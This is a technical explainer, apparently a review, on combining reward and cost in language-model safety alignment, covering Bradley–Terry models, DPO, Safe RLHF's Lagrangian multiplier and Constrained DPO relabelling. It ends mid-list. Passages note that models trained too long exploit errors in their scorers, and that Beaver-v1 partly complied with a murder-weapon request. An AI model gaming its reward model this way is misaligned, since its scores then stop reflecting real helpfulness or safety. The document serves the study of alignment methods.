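# Lagrangian penalties and relabelled preference pairs for combining reward and cost in language-model alignment

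## Preferences, rewards and a limit on average harm

Safety alignment trains a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. One family of methods gives each answer a reward r for how helpful it is and a cost c for how harmful it is. The methods then train the model to favour answers with a high combined score r − λc, where the multiplier λ sets how much a unit of harm counts against a unit of help. Researchers at Peking University did this with reinforcement learning in 2023. Since March 2024, other groups have taken a simpler approach. They use r − λc to relabel which answer is preferred in each existing pair, then train the model on the relabelled pairs without reinforcement learning.

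### One prompt, two orderings

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need for two scores with a user who asks for help in becoming a serial killer. Answer A refuses, while answer B begins to explain the planning, patience and state of mind required. B is more helpful because it does more of what the user asked, but A is less harmful. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a detailed, accurate answer to a request for a way to make methamphetamine is both helpful and extremely harmful.

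When annotators can only mark which of two responses they prefer, they have to decide for themselves how much help outweighs how much harm. Anyone who later trains on these labels can't recover that trade-off, because a preference for response A looks the same in the data whether A was safer, better written or both.

Annotators also agree less when asked for one overall preference than when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. Dai and colleagues report modest gaps, with agreement of 61.65% on overall preference, against 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Training results also favour separate labels. In experiments by Ji and colleagues, with GPT-4 as judge, a model trained on separate labels beat its starting point in 85.57% of comparisons on helpfulness and 82.57% on harmlessness, while a model trained on mixed labels did so in 65.07% and 68.64%. The two models were also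 trained with different algorithms, so the labels may explain only part of that difference.

### From pairs to scores

A preference pair is a prompt x with two answers, a chosen one (y_w, for "winner") and a rejected one (y_l, for "loser"). To get from pairs to numbers, nearly all work in this area relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

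$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer. Minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), averaged over the preference pairs, trains the model to score the chosen answer y_w higher than the rejected answer y_l.

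This loss depends only on differences between scores. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove that adding to the scores any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model under the objective described below. This freedom is harmless for rewards but matters a lot for costs, because a limit on average cost is meaningless unless the scale has a fixed zero, and comparisons alone do not supply one. Cost models in work that began with Safe RLHF therefore learn from annotators' safe-or-unsafe labels as well as from comparisons, which sets zero at the boundary between the two labels.

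### Staying near the reference model

The reference model is the model as it stood before alignment, typically after it had learned to follow instructions from example answers. Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability it gives answer y, and π(y|x) for the same probability under the model in training, which the literature calls the policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two have come apart: it is the average of log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over answers that the trained model writes, and it equals zero only when the two models agree completely. The standard objective is

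$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model, and a smaller β permits more drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a model trained on reward alone tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

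This problem has an exact solution. Take one prompt and divide the objective by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum. The task is then to minimise the average, over answers drawn from π, of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}$$

Now define a candidate policy π* by multiplying each reference probability by e^{r/β} and rescaling so that the results add up to one:

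$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In terms of π*, the expression to minimise is log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x)) − log Z(x). Its average is the KL divergence from π to π*, minus log Z(x). The log Z(x) term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimum.

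The best model is therefore the reference model with its answers reweighted. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by β, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. π* is still hard to sample from, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Reinforcement learning approaches π* by repeatedly generating answers, scoring them and adjusting the model.

### Direct preference optimization

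Rafailov and colleagues found a way round Z(x) by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Substituting the expression for each answer,

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}-\beta\log Z(x)$$

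The two β log Z(x) terms are identical and have opposite signs, so they cancel. What remains expresses the probability of a human preference through the model's own probabilities, and fitting those to the data gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

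This is an ordinary classification loss on a fixed set of pairs. Training needs no separate reward model or newly sampled answers. Each step raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

The algebra does not require r to measure helpfulness, so it still holds when r − λc replaces r, provided that the labels in the pairs follow r − λc. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) point out in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* that they do not, because annotators compared answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harm, but not for the combination. One solution is to relabel the pairs to follow r − λc.

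The derivation also assumes plentiful data and training that reaches the optimum, and real runs have neither. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained Llama-3.1 with DPO at a range of values of β and found that changing β did not predictably control drift from the reference model. At β = 0.01, answer quality collapsed. In a run on Gemma-2, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen answers. The loss allows this because it constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios, so both can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. Cherednichenko and Klypa were promoting a rival method, but their finding on β agrees with earlier theoretical work by another group. Although β is the exact weight of the penalty on drift in the formulas, its effect in a training run has to be measured.

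### A price on harm

The obvious safety requirement is c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every answer the model might give to any prompt. Dai and colleagues begin there and then retreat to an average, because their training method could not guarantee the safety of every possible answer. Most later work keeps the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le\tau$$

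Here τ is the cost limit, which Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) write as C_limit in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. Du and colleagues set it to zero. Dai and colleagues instead add a constant d to the average cost, which is equivalent to setting τ = −d.

The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the limit with a charge. For any λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)+\lambda\tau$$

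When λ is fixed, the last term is constant. The rest is the earlier problem with r − λc as the reward, so the best policy for that λ is the reference model reweighted by exp((r − λc)/β).

To see what λ does, suppose that for the serial-killer prompt the refusal has reward 0 and cost −1, and the instructions have reward 2 and cost +1. Suppose also that the reference model gives each answer half the time, β is 1 and τ is 0.

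| λ | Combined score: refusal | Combined score: instructions | Chance of instructions | Average cost | Maximum of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 12% | −0.76 | 1.43 |

At λ = 0 harm carries no penalty, and the model mostly complies. At λ = 2 it mostly refuses, and its average cost is lower than the limit requires. The right value is λ = 1, where the average cost just meets the limit. The answer with the higher combined score also changes at λ = 1, from the instructions below that value to the refusal above it. In general, the switch happens where λ equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in cost, so every pair in which the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one has its own switching point.

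The right λ is what economists call a shadow price. It equals the rate at which the best attainable objective improves as the limit loosens, and it is zero when the unconstrained optimum already satisfies the limit. The example also shows the weakness of limiting only the average, because with τ = 0 and λ = 1 the model fully complies with the limit but still gives out the instructions half the time.

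### Strong duality and the Slater condition

The last column of the table is the dual function D(λ), the largest value of L at a given multiplier λ. For every λ, D(λ) is an upper bound on the best value of the constrained problem. This is because a policy within the limit has an average cost of at most τ, so its penalty λ(E[c] − τ) is zero or negative, and subtracting it cannot lower the policy's score. The natural choice is the λ that gives the lowest bound.

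Strong duality is the claim that this lowest bound equals the best value achievable within the limit. In the example, the best policy within the limit gives each answer half the time and earns an average reward of 1 with no drift, and the minimum of D(λ) is also 1. Liu and colleagues argue that strong duality holds in general because the objective is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one. It is concave because average reward and average cost are linear in the answer probabilities and the KL term is convex.

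The usual textbook guarantee also requires the Slater condition, that some policy lies strictly within the limit. Under this condition, some finite multiplier λ minimises D(λ). Without it, such a multiplier may not exist. If τ = −1 in the example, only a model that always refuses satisfies the limit. At any finite λ, the model still has a small chance of giving the instructions, so D(λ) keeps falling as λ grows and never reaches a minimum.

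The condition is plausible for the common choice τ = 0. Liu and colleagues measured an average cost of −11.64 on 2,000 test prompts for Beaver-v1, a model the Safe RLHF team trained with reinforcement learning, so at least one policy has an average cost far below the limit. A much stricter limit or an unfamiliar cost model would need a separate check.

Concavity holds over the set of all possible distributions of answers, but not over the weights of a neural network. The network can represent only some of those distributions, and training may not find the best of them. Strong duality therefore justifies looking for a single good λ and training with it, but does not guarantee that the trained network's average harm will match the limit.

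Liu and colleagues show that the slope of D at a given λ is τ minus the average cost of the model that is best for that λ. If that model breaks the limit, the slope is negative and λ should go up. One can find λ by following the slope, retraining at each step, or by using the closed form of D to compute the minimum before any training.

### The shared data and scorers

Most experiments in this literature draw on two datasets from the Peking University group. The larger release of BeaverTails holds 333,963 safety annotations on 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs, from 16,851 prompts. The prompts come mostly from red-teaming, which deliberately tries to provoke bad output. Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model from 2023, generated the answers. A team of more than 70 crowdworkers first judged each question–answer pair as a whole against 14 categories of harm, and labelled it safe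 only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The harmlessness ranking had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one. This produced 361,903 comparisons of each kind. Workers agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time, but only 62.39% of the time on the helpfulness ranking and 60.91% on the harmlessness ranking.

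Its successor, described in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), covers 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question–answer pairs, with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. Its 166,800 comparisons include separate labels and single overall ones. The answers come from three Alpaca models built on successive generations of Llama. Researchers still use the dataset. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained models from eight families on it, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses a 10,000-example version with the original Alpaca-7B. Training newer models on old answers does not quite match the theory, since the DPO recipe draws both answers in a pair from the reference model.

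A second difficulty is that "chosen" in PKU-SafeRLHF's harmlessness labels means only the safer of two answers, and both may be bad. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge 43,452 of the pairs, and it rated 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe. The judge used a separate policy instead of the dataset's 19 categories, so the exact figure depends on that policy. Whatever the exact figure, this is a problem for relabelling, because swapping the labels on two harmful answers still leaves a harmful answer marked "chosen".

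Relabelling also needs scorers, and most studies use the Beaver reward and cost models, which the same group trained on these data. Dai and colleagues tested their first-round versions on held-out pairs. The reward model's ranking matched the annotators' on 78.13% of pairs and the cost model's on 74.47%, and the sign of the cost matched the safe-or-unsafe label for 95.62% of answers. For scorers trained on data from all three rounds of the project, these figures fell to 73.95%, 70.44% and 85.83%. The cost models are better at telling safe from unsafe than at ranking two answers by harm, so ranking errors carry over into labels based on their scores. Zero does seem to be a sound boundary between safe and unsafe answers. When Ji and colleagues asked people to grade answers for safety, a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, where the graders' scale passes from unsafe to safe.

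Signs differ from paper to paper. In the Beaver models, a positive cost means unsafe and a negative cost means safe. The example on the model card, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, is a friendly reply to "hello" that scores −10.75. In the cost comparisons, the "winner" is the more harmful answer. Other papers reverse the signs. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), for example, marks a harmless reply with +1, the label the Peking group gives a harmful one. Some papers define a safety score g that rises with safety. This report uses c = −g throughout, so higher cost always means more harm and the combined score is always r − λc.

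Experiments often use the same models to label the data and to evaluate the results. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) relabelled 10,000 BeaverTails examples with the released reward and cost models, then treated those two models as the ground truth for evaluation. This is a fair test of how well a method optimises a given score, but weaker evidence of what a human reader would call safe, because anything the models consistently misjudge affects both the labels and the evaluation.

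## Reinforcement learning with separate reward and cost models, 2023

In October 2023, Dai and colleagues released Safe RLHF. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward model alone. Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a multiplier that changes during training. The team describes it as the first combination of RLHF with safe reinforcement learning, which studies how to maximise reward under limits on cost.

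The team started from Alpaca-7B and ran the procedure three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, they gathered prompts, had the current model answer them, collected human labels, trained a reward model and a cost model on the labels, and then trained the language model against both.

### Two sets of labels

The current model writes three to six answers to each prompt, and annotators judge them in pairs, using the same separate labels as in BeaverTails. Dai and colleagues inspected at least 10% of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. When they asked annotators for a single overall preference instead, their agreement with the labels fell below 80%.

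From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the latest model themselves and added the successful prompts to the prompt set. In response to some attacks, the model partly refused and partly complied. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, for example, Beaver-v1 declined to answer but then discussed several weapons. Beaver-v3 declined and suggested contacting the police or a crisis centre.

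### The reward and cost losses

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model uses the same loss on the harmlessness rankings, plus terms that fix its zero point. Write y_h for the more harmful answer in a pair and y_s for the less harmful one. Let s(y) be +1 if annotators labelled answer y unsafe and −1 if they labelled it safe. The cost loss is

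$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_h)-c(x,y_s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(y_h)\,c(x,y_h)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s(y_s)\,c(x,y_s)\big)\big]$$

The first term trains the model to rank answers by harm. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below it. An unsafe answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13.

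These extra terms are also Bradley–Terry comparisons. They compare y with a hypothetical answer y₀ that sits exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. The probability that y is more harmful than y₀ is then σ(c(x,y) − 0) = σ(c(x,y)). Labelling y "unsafe" therefore counts as judging it more harmful than y₀, and labelling it "safe" counts as judging it less harmful.

Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on rankings alone, without the extra terms. It gave the correct sign to 55.4% of answers, little better than chance, compared with 95.62% for the full version. It also ranked pairs less accurately, at 69.5% against 74.47%. When they instead used the output of a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost, the resulting language model improved much less in harmlessness than with the full cost model.

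### PPO on the combined score

Safe RLHF trains the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the model. The language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The reward and cost models score only the finished answer, so their scores arrive at the last token. Drift from the reference model counts at every token. If r_t and c_t are the scores at token t, which are zero until the last one, and δ_t is the log of the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model, then PPO works with

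$$\hat r_t=r_t-\beta\,\delta_t,\qquad \hat c_t=c_t+\beta\,\delta_t$$

Drift thus lowers the reward and raises the cost. Two more networks, called critics, predict how much reward and cost the rest of the answer will bring. The gap between the prediction and the outcome, called the advantage, estimates how much better or worse a token turned out than expected. PPO makes tokens with a good advantage more likely, but stops adjusting a token's probability once it has changed by 10%.

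The training signal is the reward part minus λ times the cost part, all divided by 1 + λ. Before PPO's clipping, the drift terms simplify:

$$\frac{\hat r_t-\lambda\hat c_t}{1+\lambda}=\frac{r_t-\lambda c_t}{1+\lambda}-\beta\,\delta_t$$

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the training signal at a steady size. Without the division, a multiplier of 100 would make the updates roughly 100 times larger. At λ = 0 the model trains on reward alone, at λ = 1 on half the difference between reward and cost, and at a very large λ almost entirely on cost.

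Dividing r − λc by 1 + λ also makes Safe RLHF hold the model closer to the reference model as λ rises, because the objective is equivalent to r − λc with a KL coefficient of β(1 + λ). With the paper's β of 0.1, a λ of 4 gives the same balance as a KL coefficient of 0.5 in a Lagrangian whose β stays fixed. The same λ therefore has a somewhat different effect in the two settings, which matters when comparing Safe RLHF with later methods.

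The full update to the model's weights θ at step k, with learning rate η, is

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\frac{\eta}{1+\lambda_k}\nabla\big[\mathcal{L}_R(\theta_k)-\lambda_k\mathcal{L}_C^{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta_k)\big]-\eta\gamma\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PTX}}(\theta_k)$$

Here L_R and L_C^RL are PPO's losses for reward and cost, and L_PTX is the next-token loss on Alpaca's instruction data. L_PTX protects the model's general abilities. Its weight γ was 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

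### The multiplier update

After updating the model, Safe RLHF updates the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\bar c_k-\tau\big)$$

The learning rate α sets how fast λ changes, and c̄_k is a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. λ rises when the average cost exceeds the limit τ and falls when it is below, in line with the slope of the dual function. Updating ln λ keeps λ above zero, and the extra factor of λ_k comes from differentiating λ(c̄ − τ) with respect to ln λ.

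That factor makes the multiplier change quickly when it is large and slowly when it is small. With the first round's α of 0.01 and an average cost 2 above the limit, one update moves λ from 1 to 1.02, but from 5 to 5.53. At λ = 0.1, the same excess raises it by only 0.2%, so a multiplier that has dropped during a long safe stretch would take many steps to recover if harm returned.

### Six models in memory

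Ordinary PPO for language models keeps four models in memory. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, list them as the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, and add that PPO is very sensitive to its settings. Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a cost critic, for a total of six. Training updates the policy and both critics. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

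The reward and cost models each have 7 billion parameters, the same as the language model. At two bytes per parameter, these three models and the reference model take up about 56 GB, before counting the critics, gradients or optimiser state. Dai and colleagues used a server with eight 80 GB graphics cards, and each round of training took 10 to 20 hours. They estimated that annotation cost around $70,000 and training equipment about $120,000. Labelling took longer than training, with two weeks of annotation and a week of quality control per round.

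### Three rounds of Beaver

The data and settings changed from round to round:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Red-team prompts among them | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Labelled answer pairs | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs with both answers unsafe | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer | 15% | 18% | 11% |
| Cost limit τ | 0 | −3 | −3 |
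| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier learning rate α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Pairs with two unsafe answers became less common because each round's answers came from the latest model. A method that relabels a fixed dataset does not improve the answers in it.

Human annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The team also summarised head-to-head comparisons as Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Human judges put Beaver-v3 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, equivalent on the usual Elo scale to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

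The first two rounds mainly lowered cost. By the third, the model was already well below the cost limit, and training mainly raised reward. An adaptive multiplier should produce this pattern because it reduces the penalty when harm is low.

The drop from 53% to 2.45% is a result of the whole procedure, including fresh data and two rounds of red-teaming, so it is weak evidence of the multiplier's own effect. A model trained for too long also learns to exploit errors in its scorers. To avoid this, the team compared checkpoints from each run using a small human evaluation and a pair of scoring models, then kept one that had trained enough but not too much. They selected checkpoints for the rival methods in the same way, which keeps the comparison fair. However, relying on this selection means the multiplier did not prevent over-optimisation by itself.

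### An adaptive multiplier against fixed coefficients

In a separate experiment more directly relevant to the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models on r − νc and compared each with Alpaca-7B. They kept the coefficient ν fixed throughout training, at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100.

With values of 0.01 and 0.5, the models became more helpful but less harmless, and the reverse was true at 5, 10 and 100. Values of 1 and 2 avoided both extremes, but those models still improved less than the one trained with Safe RLHF.

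The experiment is good evidence that a badly chosen coefficient does harm and that the usable range is narrow, somewhere above 0.5 and below 5 for these scorers. It is weaker evidence that the multiplier has to adapt. In theory, a fixed coefficient at the right value gives the same optimum as the constrained problem, and the experiment tested no fixed values between 2 and 5. A better test would have fixed ν at the value where the adaptive run settled.

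The comparison may also have put the fixed coefficients at a disadvantage, because r − νc, as written, is not divided by 1 + ν. If the runs used that formula with the same β, then ν = 100 made the combined score about 100 times larger relative to the drift penalty. Training would then have penalized harm more strongly but also restrained drift less, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

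An adaptive multiplier has a theoretical advantage when the KL penalty is weak. In the serial-killer example, both answers have a combined score of 1 at the correct multiplier. Without a KL penalty, fixing the multiplier at that value makes every mixture of the two equally good, including one that always gives the instructions and breaks the limit. The KL penalty breaks the tie by favouring the mixture nearest the reference model, but this preference weakens as β shrinks.

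### Oscillation

Adapting the multiplier λ creates a new problem, because the model's best response depends on λ and the right change to λ depends on the model. Each is therefore updated against a version of the other that is about to change.

The same example shows the mechanism. Let p be the chance of giving the instructions. The average reward is 2p and the average cost is 2p − 1. With τ = 0 and no KL penalty, the Lagrangian is 2p − λ(2p − 1), and following its slopes with step size η gives

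$$p\leftarrow p+2\eta(1-\lambda),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta(2p-1)$$

The balance point is p = 0.5 and λ = 1. Suppose training reaches λ = 1 with p at 0.6. The average cost is over the limit, so λ rises and p starts to fall. By the time p gets back to 0.5, λ is about 1.1, so p keeps falling and the model becomes more cautious than it needs to be. λ then drops below 1, p starts to rise, and the same overshoot happens in the opposite direction.

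If both updates use the old values, each step at η = 0.1 moves the pair about 2% further from the balance point, and the distance doubles in roughly 35 steps. Updating p first and then λ, as Safe RLHF does, keeps the pair in a loop of about the same size without converging. The average over a whole loop is right, but the model at any given moment may be too harmful or too cautious, so the average offers little assurance to someone who has to release one particular model.

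A KL penalty damps the cycling because it pulls p back toward the reference model's 50%. In this toy problem, with small steps, β = 1 removes the cycling. With β = 0.1, the value used for the Beaver models, the cycling remains, but each loop is about half the size of the last. In real training, cost estimates are noisy, and a moving average lags behind the model's behaviour, which tends to make overshooting worse.

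Constrained PPO, another method from 2023, was designed to stop training from raising a reward past the point where it still tracks quality. Its developers trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, using one reward for word overlap with the human reply and another for matching its intent. Raising either reward improved an independent quality score at first and then reduced it. The developers used these turning points as targets and gave each reward its own multiplier.

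The multiplier updates were unstable, so the developers made several changes. They passed each multiplier through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1, so that the weights on the different goals always add up to a fixed total. They used very little momentum, the carry-over from earlier updates, because more momentum kept a multiplier high long after training had met its target. To check whether a target had been met, they used the rewards that answers actually earned instead of the critic's estimates, which were inaccurate early on.

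With these changes, two versions beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights over five random seeds. Both kept the model near its starting point while meeting the targets, and one also held up better than ordinary PPO when training ran three times as long. A third version, which maximised the rewards while capping each of them, did worse, and the developers blamed instability. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the quality score combined automatic text measures, so the experiment is better evidence of how multipliers behave than of safety. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single reward model that is itself a language model.

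Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ bounds the weights on reward and cost in the same way as the sigmoid. It gives reward a weight of 1/(1+λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1+λ). The cost weight equals σ(ln λ), and ln λ is the quantity that Safe RLHF updates. Bounding the weights limits the size of the swings but does not by itself remove the cycle.

Look-ahead steps directly counter the cycle. The algorithm makes a trial update to both the model and the multiplier, measures the slopes there, then returns to the starting point and uses those slopes to take the real step. In the toy problem at η = 0.1, the distance that grew by 2% per step now shrinks by about 2%. One of the algorithms in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines look-ahead steps with a pull toward the previous solution, but it was tested on a small synthetic exploration task, not on a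 language model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses a related "optimistic" update for constrained RLHF, and its guarantee covers the final model instead of an average over training.

### Safe RLHF since 2023

Safe RLHF remains a strong baseline and did best in one 2026 comparison of safety-alignment methods. It also clearly improves small modern models. Chittepu and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.2-3B. On 100 held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the same model before reinforcement learning in 76% of comparisons on helpfulness and 77% on harmlessness.

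Safe RLHF trains a model toward a cost limit but doesn't certify that the finished model meets it. HC-RLHF addresses this by training against a pessimistic estimate of average cost, equal to the measured average plus a margin that grows with the spread of the scores. It then tests the finished model on prompts held back from training, and returns no model if a statistical upper bound on the average cost is too high. In the GPT-4 comparisons, HC-RLHF beat Safe RLHF by 55% to 30% on helpfulness and 46% to 29% on harmlessness, with the rest tied.

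Chittepu and colleagues also trained models with both methods at five cost limits, with only one trial at each. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. They trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the safe-or-unsafe terms, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. The result shows that Safe RLHF can miss a strict limit on a given cost scale, but not that a human reader would judge the models that missed it unsafe.

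Much of the newer work supplies theory that the 2023 paper lacked. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) acknowledges Safe RLHF's empirical success but notes that earlier methods were supported only by experiments. It gives two algorithms that alternate between updating the model and the multiplier, need no fitted reward model and provably converge to the best solution. It also treats a conversation as open-ended, whereas Safe RLHF handles a single question and answer. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is stricter, requiring every version of the model that runs during training to satisfy the limits, including the slightly altered copies that some algorithms use to collect feedback. An oscillating multiplier would violate this requirement even if the final model were safe.

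Researchers still train on the multiplier-adjusted reward itself. Liu, Wu and colleagues treat constrained reinforcement learning as a game against an opponent who picks the multiplier. They fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a very small language model, on 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF examples. Their algorithm updates the multiplier several times for each update to the model. The penalised objective, which they minimise, fell during training. Their convergence theorem does not directly cover this case, because it assumes an objective that curves downward in the multiplier, and a Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier.

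All of these refinements still require generating and scoring new answers throughout training. Constrained DPO, published in March 2024, kept the reward model, the cost model and the multiplier but dropped the reinforcement learning.

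## Rebuilding preference pairs from the combined score, March 2024

Liu and colleagues at Tulane University developed Constrained DPO (C-DPO). The method trains a model with ordinary DPO, measures how harmful the result is, adjusts λ, relabels the training pairs using the new λ and trains again. The reward and cost models' scores on existing answers determine which answer in each pair counts as preferred, whereas in Safe RLHF the two models drive each update to the model being trained.

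### Why the original labels do not fit

The BeaverTails labels record helpfulness and harmlessness separately. DPO on the helpfulness labels maximizes reward alone (λ = 0), while DPO on the harmlessness labels minimizes cost alone, as a very large λ would. A limit on average cost usually requires a λ between these extremes, and the data has no labels that rank responses by r − λc for such a λ. Annotators could not have supplied them in advance, because the right λ depends on how harmful the model is after training.

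The two labels alone determine which answer has the higher combined score for only some pairs. If the more helpful answer is also the less harmful one, it scores higher at every λ. If it is the more harmful one, the result depends on the sizes of the differences in helpfulness and harm. The labels show only which answer is better on each measure, so these sizes come from the reward and cost models.

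### One pair at five multipliers

Suppose a prompt has two answers. Answer A is useful but dangerous, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 6. Answer B is cautious, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −4. Their combined scores are 4 − 6λ and 1 + 4λ. B's score minus A's is therefore 10λ − 3, so B scores higher only when λ is greater than 3/10.

Liu and colleagues put the combined score into the Bradley–Terry model in place of the reward:

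$$P_\lambda(B\succ A)=\sigma\big([r(B)-\lambda c(B)]-[r(A)-\lambda c(A)]\big)=\sigma(10\lambda-3)$$

| λ | Combined score of A | Combined score of B | Probability that B is preferred | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.05 | A |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.27 | A |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.73 | B |
| 1 | −2 | 5 | 0.999 | B |

These numbers can produce either a sampled or a hard training label. A sampled label is drawn at random, so at λ = 0.4 it marks B as preferred 73% of the time and A 27%. A hard label always marks the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so it is the same at λ = 0.4, where B leads by 1 point, as at λ = 1, where B leads by 7.

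### The training loop

Before training, the reward and cost models score both answers in every pair. These scores don't depend on λ or on the model being trained, so Liu and colleagues compute them once and store them. Relabelling the dataset then takes only one multiplication and one subtraction per answer.

Each round then has five steps:

1. Compute r − λc for every answer at the current λ, and mark the higher-scoring answer in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected.
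2. Run DPO on the relabelled pairs.
3. Have the resulting model answer a sample of prompts, and average the reward and cost of its answers.
4. Update the multiplier with λ ← λ + α(C̄ − τ), where C̄ is the measured average cost and α is a step size.
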